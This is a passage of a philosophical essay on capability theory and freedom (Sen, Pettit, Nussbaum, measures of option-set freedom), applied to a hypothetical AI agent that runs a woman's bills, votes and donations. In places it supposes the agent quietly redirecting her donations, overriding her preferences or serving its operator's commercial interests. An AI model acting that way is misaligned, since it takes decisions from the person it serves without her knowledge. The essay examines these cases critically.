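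Someone who picks her own treatment has control, even if the treatment fails. The unconscious patient has no control but does have effective freedom, which Sen describes in the Dewey Lectures (quoted by Alkire) as power exercised "in line with what we would have chosen and because of it". An AI agent could leave a person with very little control and a great deal of effective freedom, but only if it decides as she would have chosen and does so because she would have chosen it.

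Sen had to say what liberty is because of a theorem he published in 1970. He proved that no rule for combining people's preferences can guarantee a consistent social ranking while meeting three conditions: it works whatever those preferences are, it ranks x above y whenever everyone prefers x to y, and it lets at least two people each settle some matter in their own private sphere. Robert Nozick and others objected that Sen had misdescribed the third condition. They tied liberty to making certain choices yourself, whereas Sen was satisfied if the social ranking followed your preference on that matter. *Liberty, Preference, and Choice* (1985) argued that Sen's 1983 defence of this idea failed. The theorem holds on either reading, so it doesn't settle which one is right. The patient's case is more helpful. Most of us would think the doctors had wronged the patient if they ignored the refusal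 because someone unconscious can't choose, and that is hard to explain if liberty is only about making choices.

### Police and mosquitoes

Sen extends the idea to public services. He says the police may serve people's liberty by preventing muggings, even though the police exercise the control, because people don't want to be mugged. In *Inequality Reexamined* he applies the same reasoning to malaria. If a public health programme rids a district of the disease, the residents haven't decided to avoid it, as they might by taking tablets. But they would choose to live without it, so Sen counts its removal as a gain in their freedom as well as their health.

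He had a practical reason for this. He observes that it is often impossible to give each person "all the levers of control over her own life". Other people treat the water and inspect the lifts, for example. If we counted every such arrangement as a loss of freedom, we would have to conclude that people in well-run cities are less free than hermits.

### Cohen's two charges

The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought the word "capability" had misled Sen. In a 1993 essay he accused Sen of giving capability an "athletic" character, as though a benefit improved your life only if you had exerted yourself to get it. But goods do a lot for people who exert themselves very little. Milk nourishes a baby, and a nutrient drip nourishes an adult, without either person exercising any capability. Cohen said Sen's view "overestimates the place of freedom and activity in well-being".

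Sen answered that "athleticism was never intended". He agreed that active choice is an important part of living freely, but said that other people's choices, including public policy, can also greatly expand what a person can achieve. The malaria programme is an example.

This answer leaves Sen open to a second objection, from Cohen's *Amartya Sen's Unequal World* (1994), a review of *Inequality Reexamined*. If I can be free without doing anything, Sen may end up counting it as freedom whenever I happen to get what I want. Suppose a gardener wants rain and it rains. She has realized agency success, but she is no freer than she was, because it would have rained whatever she wanted.

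The evidence is mixed on whether Sen made this mistake. Begon (2015), in *Athletic Policy, Passive Well-Being*, quotes him as saying that a person's freedom is enhanced when something they value occurs, even if they "had nothing to do with the occurrence". That would include the rain. The definition in the Dewey Lectures excludes it, since the rain doesn't fall because she would have chosen it. This stricter definition is better, including for AI, because under the looser one a developer could claim to have made its users freer whenever things went well for them.

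Begon thinks that capability theorists have accepted a false choice. They can admit that passive benefits improve people's lives and still hold that governments should aim at freedom that involves control, since a theory of what governments owe people needn't list everything that is good for them. She disagrees with Sen less than it sounds, because she counts a person as in control when her preference settles the outcome, and gives the unconscious patient as an example. She is stricter about how the person forms the preference, which should be free of coercion, based on the relevant facts and carefully considered. Otherwise, she points out, someone could brainwash people into endorsing the right lives. The same condition matters for an AI that talks to someone every day. If the agent has slowly talked Rosa out of caring about the hospice, it can't defend cancelling her donation by saying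 that she would now choose to cancel it.

### What Pettit adds

Pettit begins his reply to Cohen by distinguishing decisive choice from decisive preference. My choice is decisive if it settles what happens, and my preference is decisive if what I am disposed to choose settles what happens, whether or not I get to choose. Pettit thinks decisive preference is enough for freedom, but that having a decisive preference takes much more than getting what I want.

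First, I must get A because I prefer A, and this connection must be one that would still hold if circumstances were slightly different. This condition rules out the rain example. Pettit tries to show only that a defender of Sen can respect the condition, not that Sen always did.

The preference must also prevail whatever its content. If I prefer A and get A, but would have got A even if I had preferred B, then I was merely lucky in what I preferred. Pettit, using an argument that goes back to Isaiah Berlin, argues that if getting what one prefers were enough for freedom, a prisoner could free himself by learning to want to stay in prison. Sen accepts this condition. In *Freedom of Choice* (1987), he objects to standard economic theory because it implies that a consumer loses nothing when every option except her favourite disappears.

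Sen never spelled out Pettit's last condition, that a person's preference must prevail without depending on anyone's favour. Pettit imagines an oil-rich ruler who decides, perhaps on a whim, to spend his income on his poorest subjects. He pays for food centres, excellent teachers, subsidized helicopters and treatment at the best hospitals abroad. Nobody has to use any of it, so the subjects' preferences prevail whatever they prefer, but only while the ruler feels generous. Pettit concludes that the subjects have good prospects of being healthy and educated but lack the capability for either, however likely the money is to keep coming.

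He supports this with another version of the prisoner argument. Suppose some subjects annoy the ruler and lose their benefits. If dependence on favour were compatible with freedom, they could free themselves by learning to flatter him. Flattery might be wise, but it would be strange to call the result freedom.

A critic could reply that the assurance of a good life matters, not the power to turn it down. We might, for example, guarantee everyone's health without letting anyone opt out. Pettit answers that whoever can stop people from opting out can presumably also stop them from opting in, so people would still have to stay on good terms with the guarantor. This seems right about software, since a developer that can make an agent ignore Rosa's refusals can also make it ignore her requests.

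Pettit's conditions also complicate Sen's own examples. The unconscious patient meets all three if the law requires doctors to follow the patient's recorded wishes, but fails the third if the doctors just happen to be respectful. The malaria example is hard to square with the second, because one resident who wanted the mosquitoes back wouldn't get them. Pettit defends the police example by arguing that other citizens share my preference not to be mugged, and that the police would have to change their ways if they stopped answering to citizens generally. This makes my preference effective only as part of a group's, and he admits that such freedom may be very modest. Public services can hardly follow each person's preference separately, since a district can't have malaria for some residents and not for others. That limit doesn't apply to Rosa's agent, which acts for one person and could follow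 her preferences even if no other tenant shared them.

### Why Sen keeps domination separate

Pettit's third condition comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy, which understands freedom as non-domination. A person is dominated if someone else has the power to interfere arbitrarily in her choices, even if they never use it. For example, a wife is dominated if the law lets her husband rule her, however kind he is. Pettit thinks that Sen's theory, properly developed, leads to the same conclusion.

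Sen did not accept that depending on other people's goodwill makes someone unfree. As Begon reports, his reply in *Symposium on Amartya Sen's philosophy* (2001) compares two disabled women who can go out whenever they like, one because volunteers always help her and the other because she has servants who must obey. Sen holds that they have the same capability. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009) he adds a third woman, who has nobody to help her and has to stay at home. If we call the woman with volunteers unfree because she depends on goodwill, we put her in the same category as the woman who can't leave the house and ignore a difference that matters greatly to both. Sen agrees that dependence on goodwill matters, but he wants to record it as a separate aspect of freedom and not include it in the definition of capability.

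Begon agrees with Pettit, at least about policy, because people can't plan their lives around help that may stop and shouldn't have to win the helpers' favor. But that is a reason for a government to entitle people to help instead of leaving them to rely on goodwill. Sen could support this and still hold that the volunteers have given the woman a real opportunity.

Sen's separation is more useful for measuring how an AI agent affects someone. Suppose an agent lets a man with severe arthritis run his own business, but its developer could shut it down at any time. With a single verdict, we would have to call him free or unfree. With two, we can say that he has gained a great deal of capability and that he keeps it only as long as the developer allows. The first is a reason to keep the agent, and the second is a reason to give him a contract that the developer can't cancel at will.

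In a footnote, Begon suggests replacing the servants with machines to avoid worries about employing servants. A machine that only its owner could command would fit the example well, but another party can change how Rosa's agent behaves.

### Virtual control

Pettit doesn't expect people to supervise everything that others do for them. Helpers may follow a person's past instructions, or guess what she wants knowing that she will dismiss them if they guess badly. In a looser arrangement, which he calls virtual control, the person lets things run as they are only because the results suit her. If they stopped suiting her, she would step in and change the arrangement. She is in control even while she does nothing, as a rider can be in control of a horse that already knows the way home.

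Virtual control is the most promising defence of a general instruction like Rosa's, since she is happy with the agent and can switch it off. On Pettit's description, virtual control also requires that Rosa can tell when the results stop suiting her, and that the arrangement continues because she is satisfied with them. Her preference isn't controlling anything if she would leave the agent on regardless of the results, because cancelling is a chore or because she no longer knows which bills are due when.

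### Three tests for Rosa's agent

Pettit was writing about people and governments, but we can turn his conditions into tests for an AI agent. Would the result change if the person changed her mind? Could the developer, or the company that operates the service, make the agent stop complying with her? Can she detect and correct a gradual departure from what she wants?

Rosa's record can't show whether the agent responds to a change of mind. Suppose it voted for new boilers in the tenants' ballot, as she would have. It may have done so because she wanted them, or because a warm flat is good for her blood pressure. To find out, we have to ask how it would have voted if she had wanted the association to repair the lift first, for the sake of a neighbour on the fifth floor. This is easier to check with software than with doctors, because a tester can run two copies of the agent with records that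 are identical except that Rosa prefers the lift in one of them, and compare the votes. If both copies vote for boilers, the agent's vote matched Rosa's preference only by luck.

The tester should include preferences that the agent has reason to resist. An agent scored on Rosa's health and savings will probably change her dentist when she asks, because her choice of dentist doesn't affect its score. The rent strike is a harder case, because withholding the rent threatens her savings. If the agent follows her wishes only when they are good for her, she is in the prisoner's position, free only as long as she wants the right thing. We first have to decide which options are properly hers. An agent that refuses to forge temperature readings doesn't reduce her freedom over her own rent.

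The answer to the second question is almost certainly yes. The developer can replace the model overnight, and the operator can rank a business partner's electricity tariff above a cheaper one. If the agent could decline Rosa's instructions whenever it saw fit, she would depend on its favour too. Pettit allows that dependence on favour comes in degrees. Rosa would be less dependent if she had an enforceable contract, a rival service that accepts her records, or a model that runs on her own computer and that no company can alter. Unlike the ruler's subjects, who have nowhere else to go, she could also go back to paying her own bills, since she managed her own affairs until a year ago. That option protects her less with every year she doesn't use it.

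Rosa can detect drift more easily in some matters than in others. She goes to her medical appointments, so she would soon notice if the agent booked a doctor she disliked. She would also notice an empty fridge. But if the agent moved her forty dollars a month from the hospice to another charity, she wouldn't notice unless she read her bank statement, which is better evidence than the agent's summary of its own conduct. She hasn't read a tenants' notice in a year, so she has the least virtual control over the ballots, even if the agent has cast every vote as she would have.

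Rosa therefore has a good deal of effective freedom over her appointments and probably little over her donations and votes, and for all three she depends on the developer's goodwill. The remedies are fairly easy. The agent could ask her before it redirects a donation or casts a vote, and a record kept by an outside party could show her what it did.

### How well can AI predict a person's choices?

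An AI agent that decides for people without asking them has to predict what they would choose. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer as that person would. On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the simulations matched about 69% of the participants' answers. The participants themselves repeated only about 81% of their answers when they took the survey again two weeks later. The researchers divided the first number by the second and reported an accuracy of 85%.

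Later work made this early and influential result look less impressive. In 2025 Olivier Toubia, who studies marketing at Columbia University, and his colleagues published answers from more than 2,000 Americans to more than 500 questions each. The team used these answers to build "digital twins", language models prompted to respond as particular people. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement* (Peng, Toubia and colleagues, 2025) compared people with their twins in 19 preregistered studies, some using material that the twins could not have seen.

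The twins were about 75% accurate, but simple personas based only on demographic facts were just as accurate, and the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers was only about 0.2. Accuracy can be high when correlation is low because a guess based on what most people would choose is often right. If 75 of 100 tenants would rather pay their rent than strike, a system that predicts "pay" for everyone is right 75% of the time without distinguishing between any of them. Correlation measures how well the twins' answers reflect which people differ from the rest, and in which direction. A correlation of 0.2 means that the twins' answers account for about 4% of the variation between people, though people's own inconsistency must explain some of the rest.

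Detailed personal information improved the correlation, so the twins' answers reflected something about individuals. The twins did worse on political questions than on social and personality ones. They were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views, so they may be less accurate for a tenant deciding whether to join a rent strike. Both studies used models that are now well over a year old and tested survey answers and short tasks. An agent with a year of someone's email might do much better.

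But even a very accurate predictor might fail Pettit's conditions. A system that relies on demographic personas and votes for boilers because most women of fifty-six want them may be right about Rosa, but her own preference plays no part in the vote. Similarly, a file of the participants' answers from two weeks earlier would have matched 81% of their answers at the retest, well ahead of the simulations, but it would have been wrong every time someone had changed their mind.

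Better models could fix some of this by updating quickly and tailoring their predictions to the individual. But accuracy doesn't determine how the system uses its predictions. A company that wants to sell Rosa an overpriced tariff also benefits from knowing what she would choose. Accuracy also doesn't prevent a developer from changing the agent next month, or help Rosa notice the change.

On some matters, a person may also have no preference to predict. Pettit assumes that what a person would have chosen reflects a disposition she has, as the patient's refusal presumably did. But Rosa has never thought about whether quick repairs for her neighbours are worth more than last winter's refund, and she might decide either way, depending on whom she talked to first. If the agent picks one and she later approves, it hasn't followed her preference, because she had none until it picked. Her preference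 can settle the matter only if the agent asks her and gives her time to form one.

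## How do lists of central capabilities treat self-determination?

If Rosa has never thought about whether quick repairs are worth more than last winter's refund, she has to work out what she wants before anyone can act on it. Martha Nussbaum thinks a just society owes every citizen the ability to work this out. She includes it in her list of ten central capabilities and thinks no amount of health or money can make up for lacking it.

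In *Capabilities and Human Rights*, Nussbaum (1997) lists ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; living with other species; play; and control over one's environment. The list is her answer to what a life worthy of human dignity requires, and she keeps revising it. After visiting development projects in India, she gave more weight to bodily integrity, dignity and control over one's environment. She found this odd because Western feminists had often criticized these features as "male" and "Western".

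### Practical reason and control over one's environment

Nussbaum defines practical reason as being able "to form a conception of the good" and to reflect critically on how one plans one's life. She says this entails protecting freedom of conscience and religious observance. Practical reason involves more than choosing. A man who makes hundreds of choices a week about what to eat, wear and watch isn't using it if he never asks what he is doing with his life. A hospital patient may be using it a great deal even though she can choose almost nothing.

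Control over one's environment has a political part and a material part. The political part is being able to participate effectively in the political choices that govern one's life, with rights of free speech and association. The material part is being able to hold property and seek employment, and being free from unwarranted searches. In a later version of the list, in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, Nussbaum (2003) adds that people should be able to exercise practical reason in their jobs and form relationships of mutual recognition with other workers.

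Nussbaum doesn't require owners to manage what they own, so Rosa keeps her material control while the agent pays her bills. It is less clear that she keeps her political control, because Nussbaum describes it as taking part in politics, and the agent votes in Rosa's place. But most of what Rosa may have lost at home falls under practical reason.

### A meal and a job

Nussbaum says that practical reason and affiliation "organize and suffuse" the other capabilities and make their pursuit truly human. They organize the others because people use them to decide, often together, how much of their lives to give to health, work or play. They suffuse the others because people also exercise them within each activity. For example, people eat to stay alive, as other animals do, but they also cook for their friends and refuse meat on principle.

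Suppose Rosa's AI agent orders every meal to suit her blood pressure, and she eats whatever arrives without thinking about it. In *Functioning and Capability*, Crocker explains that Sen treats choosing as a functioning of its own, whereas Nussbaum treats it as a dimension of every human functioning. On Sen's view, Rosa is still well nourished but has lost the separate functioning of choosing, while on Nussbaum's the nourishment itself is worth less. In *Creating Capabilities* (2011), Nussbaum compares people who are well fed but have no power to plan their own diet and health to infants in someone's care.

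A job can fall short in the same way. A hospital laundry might pay well but use a headset to instruct each worker what to lift next, and leave nobody time to talk. Its workers would have employment and an income, which is all the 1997 wording requires, but they would lack both things the later version adds.

Nussbaum asks only that people be able to plan. Requiring them to plan every meal would be harsh, since most people sometimes eat what someone else has planned. She also doesn't think dependence is degrading. In the 2003 article, she criticizes Kant and the social contract tradition for picturing citizens as independent adults, when everyone starts life helpless and many people end it that way. She thinks human dignity is the dignity of a needy animal. On this view, a man with dementia doesn't lose dignity when his daughter chooses his meals. Rosa's case is different because she could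 plan her own meals.

### Thresholds without substitution

Nussbaum argues that a society must bring every citizen up to a threshold in each capability on the list, and that it can't satisfy the need for one by supplying more of another. She says a society that neglects one capability to promote the rest has "shortchanged" its citizens, however rich they are. She allows governments to set temporary priorities when they can't do everything at once. She wants to limit the use of cost-benefit analysis, because it lets a large enough gain in one capability outweigh any loss in another.

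To see how the rules work, suppose we could score three of Rosa's capabilities out of ten, with every threshold at 5. The last column adds the scores, which Nussbaum would not do.

| | Health | Material control | Practical reason | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the agent** | 4 | 6 | 7 | 17 |
| **With an agent that consults her** | 8 | 8 | 6 | 22 |
| **With an agent that takes over** | 9 | 9 | 4 | 22 |

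Rosa's total is the same with both agents, but only the one that consults her keeps her above every threshold. Her practical reason still falls from 7 to 6 with that agent, so a loss of self-direction isn't always unjust under Nussbaum's rules. Rosa is below the threshold for health before she has an agent, and below the one for practical reason with the agent that takes over. Nussbaum would call both situations unjust, and we would need another theory to judge which is better for her.

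On this view, therefore, an AI that improves people's health and income while they plan less of their lives is unjust only if it leaves some of them unable to plan enough. It might even help them plan more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a poor single parent who can hold a job or look after her children properly, but not both. An AI agent that arranged her shifts, childcare and benefits could make both possible and leave her time to think about what she wants to do next.

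It is hard to say how much planning is enough. Nussbaum leaves the details of her list to citizens, legislatures and courts, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics* reports that she considers the list "thick" but "vague". A government can test whether people can read, but there is no obvious test for practical reason. At a minimum, Rosa should probably know roughly what the agent decides for her and be able to redirect it.

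Governments, not software companies, have the duty to secure these thresholds. Nussbaum argues that securing people's rights takes more than not interfering with them. She prefers the Indian constitution, which guarantees citizens certain freedoms, to the First Amendment in the United States, which only limits what Congress may do. On the Indian model, private bodies can violate rights too. A government that followed her approach might have to act if commercial software left many people unable to plan their lives, even if the government itself had never interfered with anyone's plans.

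### Should governments make people decide?

Although Nussbaum values practical reason so highly, she doesn't want governments to make people use it. She says that they should secure capabilities and leave the functionings to each person. People may choose celibacy, or work so hard that they never play. The Amish, a Christian community in North America, think it wrong to take part in politics. They can support everyone's right to vote, but compulsory voting would violate their beliefs.

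She bases this rule on the importance of practical reason itself. A government that forced people to use every capability on the list would override their own judgment about how to live. A law that required Rosa to make a certain number of decisions a week would override her judgment in the same way.

Nussbaum makes an exception for children. Governments may require them to function in certain ways, such as by attending school, but must justify this by the capabilities the children will have as adults. A school could therefore stop a fourteen-year-old from letting an AI choose all her subjects, but at thirty she could let it choose her evening classes. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum also allows governments to promote some functionings in adults when other capabilities depend on them, within limits set by respect for people's choices. Practical reason is an obvious candidate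 if it organizes all the other capabilities. That might justify a mild measure, such as requiring an AI agent to ask its user before it signs a two-year contract.

Robeyns (2016), in *Capabilitarianism*, would allow more exceptions. She argues that adults make systematic mistakes, so a capability theory can, without inconsistency, protect them from some of their own choices. This could justify making people practise deciding or, equally, letting a good agent decide for them. She also argues that a generous welfare state may ask its citizens to acquire certain functionings in return, such as literacy or a language that helps them find work. The second argument extends more clearly to practical reason, since a society that relies on juries, for example, could ask people to stay able to weigh evidence.

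### Does someone who never plans still have the capability?

Nussbaum distinguishes three kinds of capability. Basic capabilities are innate, and most infants have the basic capability for practical reason. Internal capabilities are developed states of the person, such as an adult's ability to think for herself. Combined capabilities are internal capabilities plus the outside conditions that let people exercise them. Citizens of a repressive state may have the internal capability to speak their minds, but they lack the combined capability because speaking out isn't safe. She argues that governments should aim to secure combined capabilities.

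Nussbaum says that people whose plans leave some capabilities unused are hardly harmed by having the choice. A retired judge who leaves her affairs to an AI agent for a year but could take them back over a weekend still has the full capability of practical reason. A man who has had an agent since he was eleven and has never planned even a holiday may never have developed the internal capability for practical reason. A tenant whose landlord will deal only with AI agents has that internal capability but may lack the external conditions for using it.

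Rosa ran her own life for decades, so she surely had the internal capability a year ago, and she can still switch the agent off at any time. But Nussbaum requires more of outside conditions than the absence of barriers. She says that a citizen who is systematically deprived of information about religion doesn't really have religious liberty, even if the state puts nothing in her way. Similarly, Rosa can't reflect critically on decisions that she doesn't know the agent is making. If it never tells her which options it turned down, she lacks the combined capability in those matters.

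Nussbaum's examples can make disuse look safer than it is. Someone can be celibate for twenty years and keep the capability she isn't using, but planning a life may be more like speaking a language, which people lose without practice. How fast they lose it is an empirical question, and it is hard to observe because a person who can't plan and a person who prefers not to may behave the same way. Nussbaum admits that it is sometimes easier to find out how healthy people are than how healthy they could be, and that we have to work with the information we have. If Rosa plans nothing for ten years, that is some evidence that she no longer can, but asking her to manage a month by herself would provide better evidence.

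### Three alternatives to Nussbaum's list

Sen refuses to endorse a fixed list of central capabilities. According to Nussbaum, this is because he respects democratic deliberation and wants people to settle such questions themselves. In a 2004 essay, Sen explained that he objected only to a single canonical list chosen by theorists without public discussion. He added that priorities change with circumstances. In India in 1947, it made sense to concentrate on basic health and schooling, but internet access has since become important too. This flexibility is useful because it allows lists to include new capabilities, such as being able to find out what your software has agreed to on your behalf, which hardly anyone would have thought to list in 1997.

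Nussbaum replies that freedom in general is too vague a goal. Some freedoms conflict with others, and some are trivial, such as the freedom to ride a motorcycle without a helmet. When she pressed Sen on this in a public discussion in 2001, he answered that freedom is always good in itself, though people can use it badly. She wasn't satisfied, because an employer's freedom to discriminate seems to her bad in itself.

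On Sen's view, no philosopher can say in advance that Rosa has ceded too much, and her society has to debate it. But people may not notice what they have lost. Sen cited a survey from 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine, in which only 2.5% of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 48.5% of widowers, although Indian widows were notoriously unhealthy. People who have stopped planning their lives might be just as unlikely to report that anything is missing. Sen would rely on open debate to reveal such losses, which works only if enough people still think about these questions. Nussbaum has an advantage, because she holds that a demand can be justified long before most people accept it.

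Rutger Claassen, a Dutch political philosopher, derives a list from agency itself. In *Capabilities in a Just Society* (2018), he argues that people are entitled to the capabilities they need to move freely and autonomously between social practices, such as jobs, faiths and relationships. Self-determination therefore justifies everything else on the list. If society owes Rosa good health because she needs it to act as an agent, an AI that improved her health by weakening her agency would defeat the purpose. But many of the decisions she has ceded wouldn't matter on this view, because she can let the AI choose her electricity tariff for ever and still be able to change jobs or join the strike. However, the approach seems to give the wrong reason for helping people who can't be agents. Someone with advanced dementia is surely owed relief from pain for her own sake, as Nussbaum's picture of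 humans as needy animals implies.

In *Disadvantage* (2007), Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit tested and extended Nussbaum's list by interviewing people in Britain and Israel. They emphasize security, concluding that governments should give people genuine opportunities for secure functionings. If two people have the same job and wage, but one could lose her job next week, she is worse off.

This is partly a reason to cede decisions, because an agent that never forgets to pay the rent makes Rosa's home more secure. But ceding them also concentrates her risks, since one long outage could interrupt her rent, food and medical care at once. Wolff and de-Shalit call a functioning fertile if having it tends to promote others, and planning could well be one of these. If Rosa can still plan, she can rebuild her other arrangements when the agent fails. So even someone who doesn't value self-determination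 for its own sake has a reason to protect it.

### Nussbaum's list in AI ethics

Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, use Nussbaum's list to assess AI tools. They count a tool as ethically controversial if it harms central capabilities. Since a tool usually helps only people in the right circumstances, they ask which circumstances its designers have taken for granted. For example, one American health algorithm used medical spending to measure medical need. It rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients, because spending reflects need well only among people who have access to care.

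Ratti and Graves propose an internal company audit to catch such errors. The developers document how they built the tool, and software flags the passages that are relevant to users' circumstances. Ethicists or social scientists then study those passages and meet the developers to improve the design.

Ratti and Graves's main example is an AI tool that selects people with diabetes for a meal delivery programme. They say its designers shouldn't assume, for example, that everyone has a freezer and a microwave. The designers should also consider health agency, the health policy scholar Jennifer Prah Ruger's term for people's ability to achieve the health goals they value. Ratti and Graves argue that delivering meals without considering health agency is ineffective, because adults generally choose what they eat. This is a weaker reason than Nussbaum's. If an AI could make people eat well without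 any choice, their reason would no longer apply, but Nussbaum would still object.

Ratti and Graves mention practical reason only once, as one of the capabilities that compulsory schooling might expand. They accept that society may not trade one central capability for another, but for simplicity they examine only health. Auditors who did the same could approve Rosa's agent without asking how much of her life she still plans. Ratti and Graves's method would also work for practical reason if auditors asked what a user needs to keep planning her life while using the agent. For example, she would need records she can understand and time to read the agent's messages.

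### Does the list impose one ideal of life?

Not everyone wants to direct their own life. Nuns take vows of obedience, and many people are content to follow the customs they grew up with. A critic could say that Nussbaum has taken an ideal from modern liberal societies and made it a standard for everyone. If that is right, her case against ceding decisions might be only a preference for one way of living.

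Nussbaum replies by distinguishing her view from those of John Stuart Mill and Joseph Raz, who thought autonomy was essential to a valuable life. She agrees with John Rawls that a state that endorsed their view would show too little respect for citizens whose religions don't value autonomy. She asks people to accept only that everyone should have the capabilities on a short list, not that using them makes a life better. A Catholic who defers to the Church can accept this, and so can a woman who believes in the seclusion of women and will use few of these liberties herself. Nussbaum would respect people who prefer an authoritarian religion or relationship, as long as society firmly guarantees them basic opportunities and ways to leave.

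This is a good defence of the list, but it is hard to reconcile with some of her other remarks. If practical reason makes eating and working truly human, it is hard to see how a life without it could be just as good. She can reply that her harshest phrase, "a merely animal level of satisfaction", describes what people get from a society that overrides their political liberties, not the life of someone who chooses obedience. Guaranteeing a way out isn't neutral either, because children in a strict community can't use it unless somebody teaches them to question how they live, and some of them will then leave.

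Someone who would rather let software run her life deserves the same respect as the nun. Nussbaum would not want a government to treat that life as inferior, but she would want to know whether the person could leave it. Unlike a nun thinking of leaving her convent, Rosa does not know what rules her agent has been following.

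## How can the freedom in a set of options be measured?

Some of those rules determine which options Rosa hears about. Suppose she has to renew her health insurance and 40 plans are available, ten of each of four types. Network plans are cheap but cover only the insurer's own doctors, while open plans cover any doctor at a higher price. High-deductible plans have low monthly bills, but Rosa would pay the first few thousand dollars of any treatment herself. Fixed-fee plans charge a set amount for each visit.

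Her agent could shortlist three network plans from the 40, or one network plan, one open plan and one high-deductible plan. The plan that suits her best today, a network plan, is on both shortlists. Most people would probably say that the mixed shortlist leaves her more freedom, but that either shortlist leaves her less than all 40 plans did. Economists and computer scientists have proposed several measures of the freedom in a set of options, and only some of them support this judgment.

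### The best-element rule

Standard consumer theory values an option set by its best element. If u(x) is how good option x is for the person, the value of a set A is

V(A) = max u(x), taken over the options x in A.

If Rosa rates her favourite plan 10 out of 10 and every other plan lower, the full market and each shortlist are worth 10. A list containing only that plan would also be worth 10.

As noted earlier, Sen objects that this rule counts no loss of freedom when every option but the favourite disappears. In the same lecture, he separates three questions that economists had tended to treat as one: how much freedom a person has, how much it contributes to her well-being, and how much it should count when we judge a society. We might reasonably think that Rosa is no worse off for losing 37 plans she would never have bought, but it doesn't follow that she is as free as before.

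Sen also suggests including the alternatives in the description of a choice. Choosing x from a large set S, which he writes x/S, is then a different act from choosing x from a smaller set T. Picking a plan from 40 differs from picking the same plan from three, just as fasting differs from starving. The notation shows that the two choices differ, but we still need a measure of how much they differ.

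### Counting the options

In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, the economists Pattanaik and Xu (1990) left preferences out altogether. They asked how we should rank option sets if we care only about freedom of choice, and proposed three axioms:

- All sets with just one option offer the same freedom.
- A set of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change how they rank against each other.

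Each axiom seems reasonable on its own. If the ranking is also transitive, so that A ranks above C whenever A ranks above B and B above C, the axioms together imply that one set offers more freedom than another exactly when it has more options.

The proof starts with two sets that differ in a single option, such as {a, c, d} and {b, c, d}. By the first axiom, {a} and {b} tie. By the third, the sets still tie after we add c and then d to both. We can turn any set into any other set of the same size by swapping one option at a time, so all sets of the same size tie. The second axiom ranks {a, b} above {a}, and by the third, this ranking holds when we add the same options to both. Any set therefore ranks above the same set with one option removed. Since sets of the same size tie, larger sets always rank above smaller ones.

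This rule gives the full market a score of 40 and each shortlist a score of 3. Pattanaik and Xu themselves call simple counting a "naive principle", and we can read their theorem as a reason to give up one of the axioms.

Sen objected that we can't judge how much freedom a set offers without considering how the person values its options. Three plans that Rosa would find dreadful give her less freedom than three good ones. If he is right, we should reject the first axiom, because someone whose only plan covers the treatment she needs is better placed than someone whose only plan doesn't, even though neither has a choice.

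The third axiom fails for a different reason. It ignores how similar the options are. Suppose a set containing one network plan offers as much freedom as a set containing one open plan. If we add a second, nearly identical network plan to both sets, the axiom implies that they still offer equal freedom. But only the second set now offers a real choice, since the two plans in the first are nearly the same.

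Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, describes a ranking on which freedom increases only if both the number of options and the quality of the best one increase. Rosa's two shortlists tie on both, so this ranking doesn't help her distinguish them.

### Flexibility

In 1979 the economist David Kreps proposed a reason to value options that we don't expect to choose. We are often unsure what we will want when the time comes, and a larger set is more likely to contain it. Kenneth Arrow later applied this idea to freedom and gave each possible taste a probability. The value of a set is then

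F(A) = Σ p(s) × max u(x, s),

where s stands for a taste the person may turn out to have, p(s) is its probability, and the maximum is again over the options in A.

Suppose the agent draws up the shortlist in October and Rosa chooses in December, when she will know more about her health and finances. The table gives invented ratings for the best plan of each type. For simplicity, assume that each type's best plan stays the same whatever she turns out to want, and that the agent includes that plan whenever it shortlists the type.

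| What Rosa turns out to want | Probability | Network | Open | High-deductible | Fixed-fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same as today | 0.5 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| A specialist outside the network | 0.2 | 4 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Lower monthly bills | 0.2 | 5 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Frequent appointments | 0.1 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 9 |

With all 40 plans, she gets the highest rating in every row, so F = 0.5 × 10 + 0.2 × 9 + 0.2 × 9 + 0.1 × 9 = 9.5. The mixed shortlist lacks only the fixed-fee plan and scores 9.2. The three network plans score 7.4, the same as the best of them alone, so the other two add nothing to F.

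The ranking of the shortlists doesn't depend on the probabilities I made up. Foster describes a stricter test, under which one set offers at least as much freedom as another if its best option is at least as good under every taste the person might have. The mixed shortlist passes because it ties in two rows and is better in the other two. But the test often can't rank two sets. If one of the other network plans rated 7 for frequent appointments, each shortlist would be better in some row, so neither would rank above the other.

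Flexibility also depends on how much the evaluator claims to know about the person's tastes. If the agent is certain of Rosa's tastes, only one row matters and the formula reduces to the best-element rule. At the other extreme, Foster notes that Arrow's version can reduce to counting when every possible preference ordering is equally likely. So the more confident an agent is that it knows Rosa's tastes, the less freedom it will think it is taking from her by shortening the list. Given how poorly the digital twins told individuals apart, an agent should be slow to assume that it knows a person's tastes.

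A defender of Sen will also complain that flexibility values unchosen options only as insurance against a change of mind.

### Diversity

Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, were interested in questions such as what it means to value biodiversity, and what advice we could give Noah about which species to save. Their answer also works for insurance plans. List the attributes that matter, give each a weight, and add up the weights of all the attributes that at least one member of the set has:

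D(A) = Σ w(f), taken over every attribute f that some option in A has.

Each attribute counts only once, however many options share it. Suppose each type of plan is an attribute worth 10, and each plan also has a unique feature worth 1. The full market, with 40 plans of four types, scores 4 × 10 + 40 × 1 = 80. The three network plans are all of one type, so they score 10 + 3 = 13. The mixed shortlist has three plans of different types, so it scores 30 + 3 = 33.

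The result depends heavily on the weights. With the current weights, the mixed shortlist beats a list of all ten network plans, which scores 20. If each plan's unique feature were worth 3, the ten network plans would score higher, by 40 to 39. If the types were worth nothing, the ranking would depend only on the number of plans in each list.

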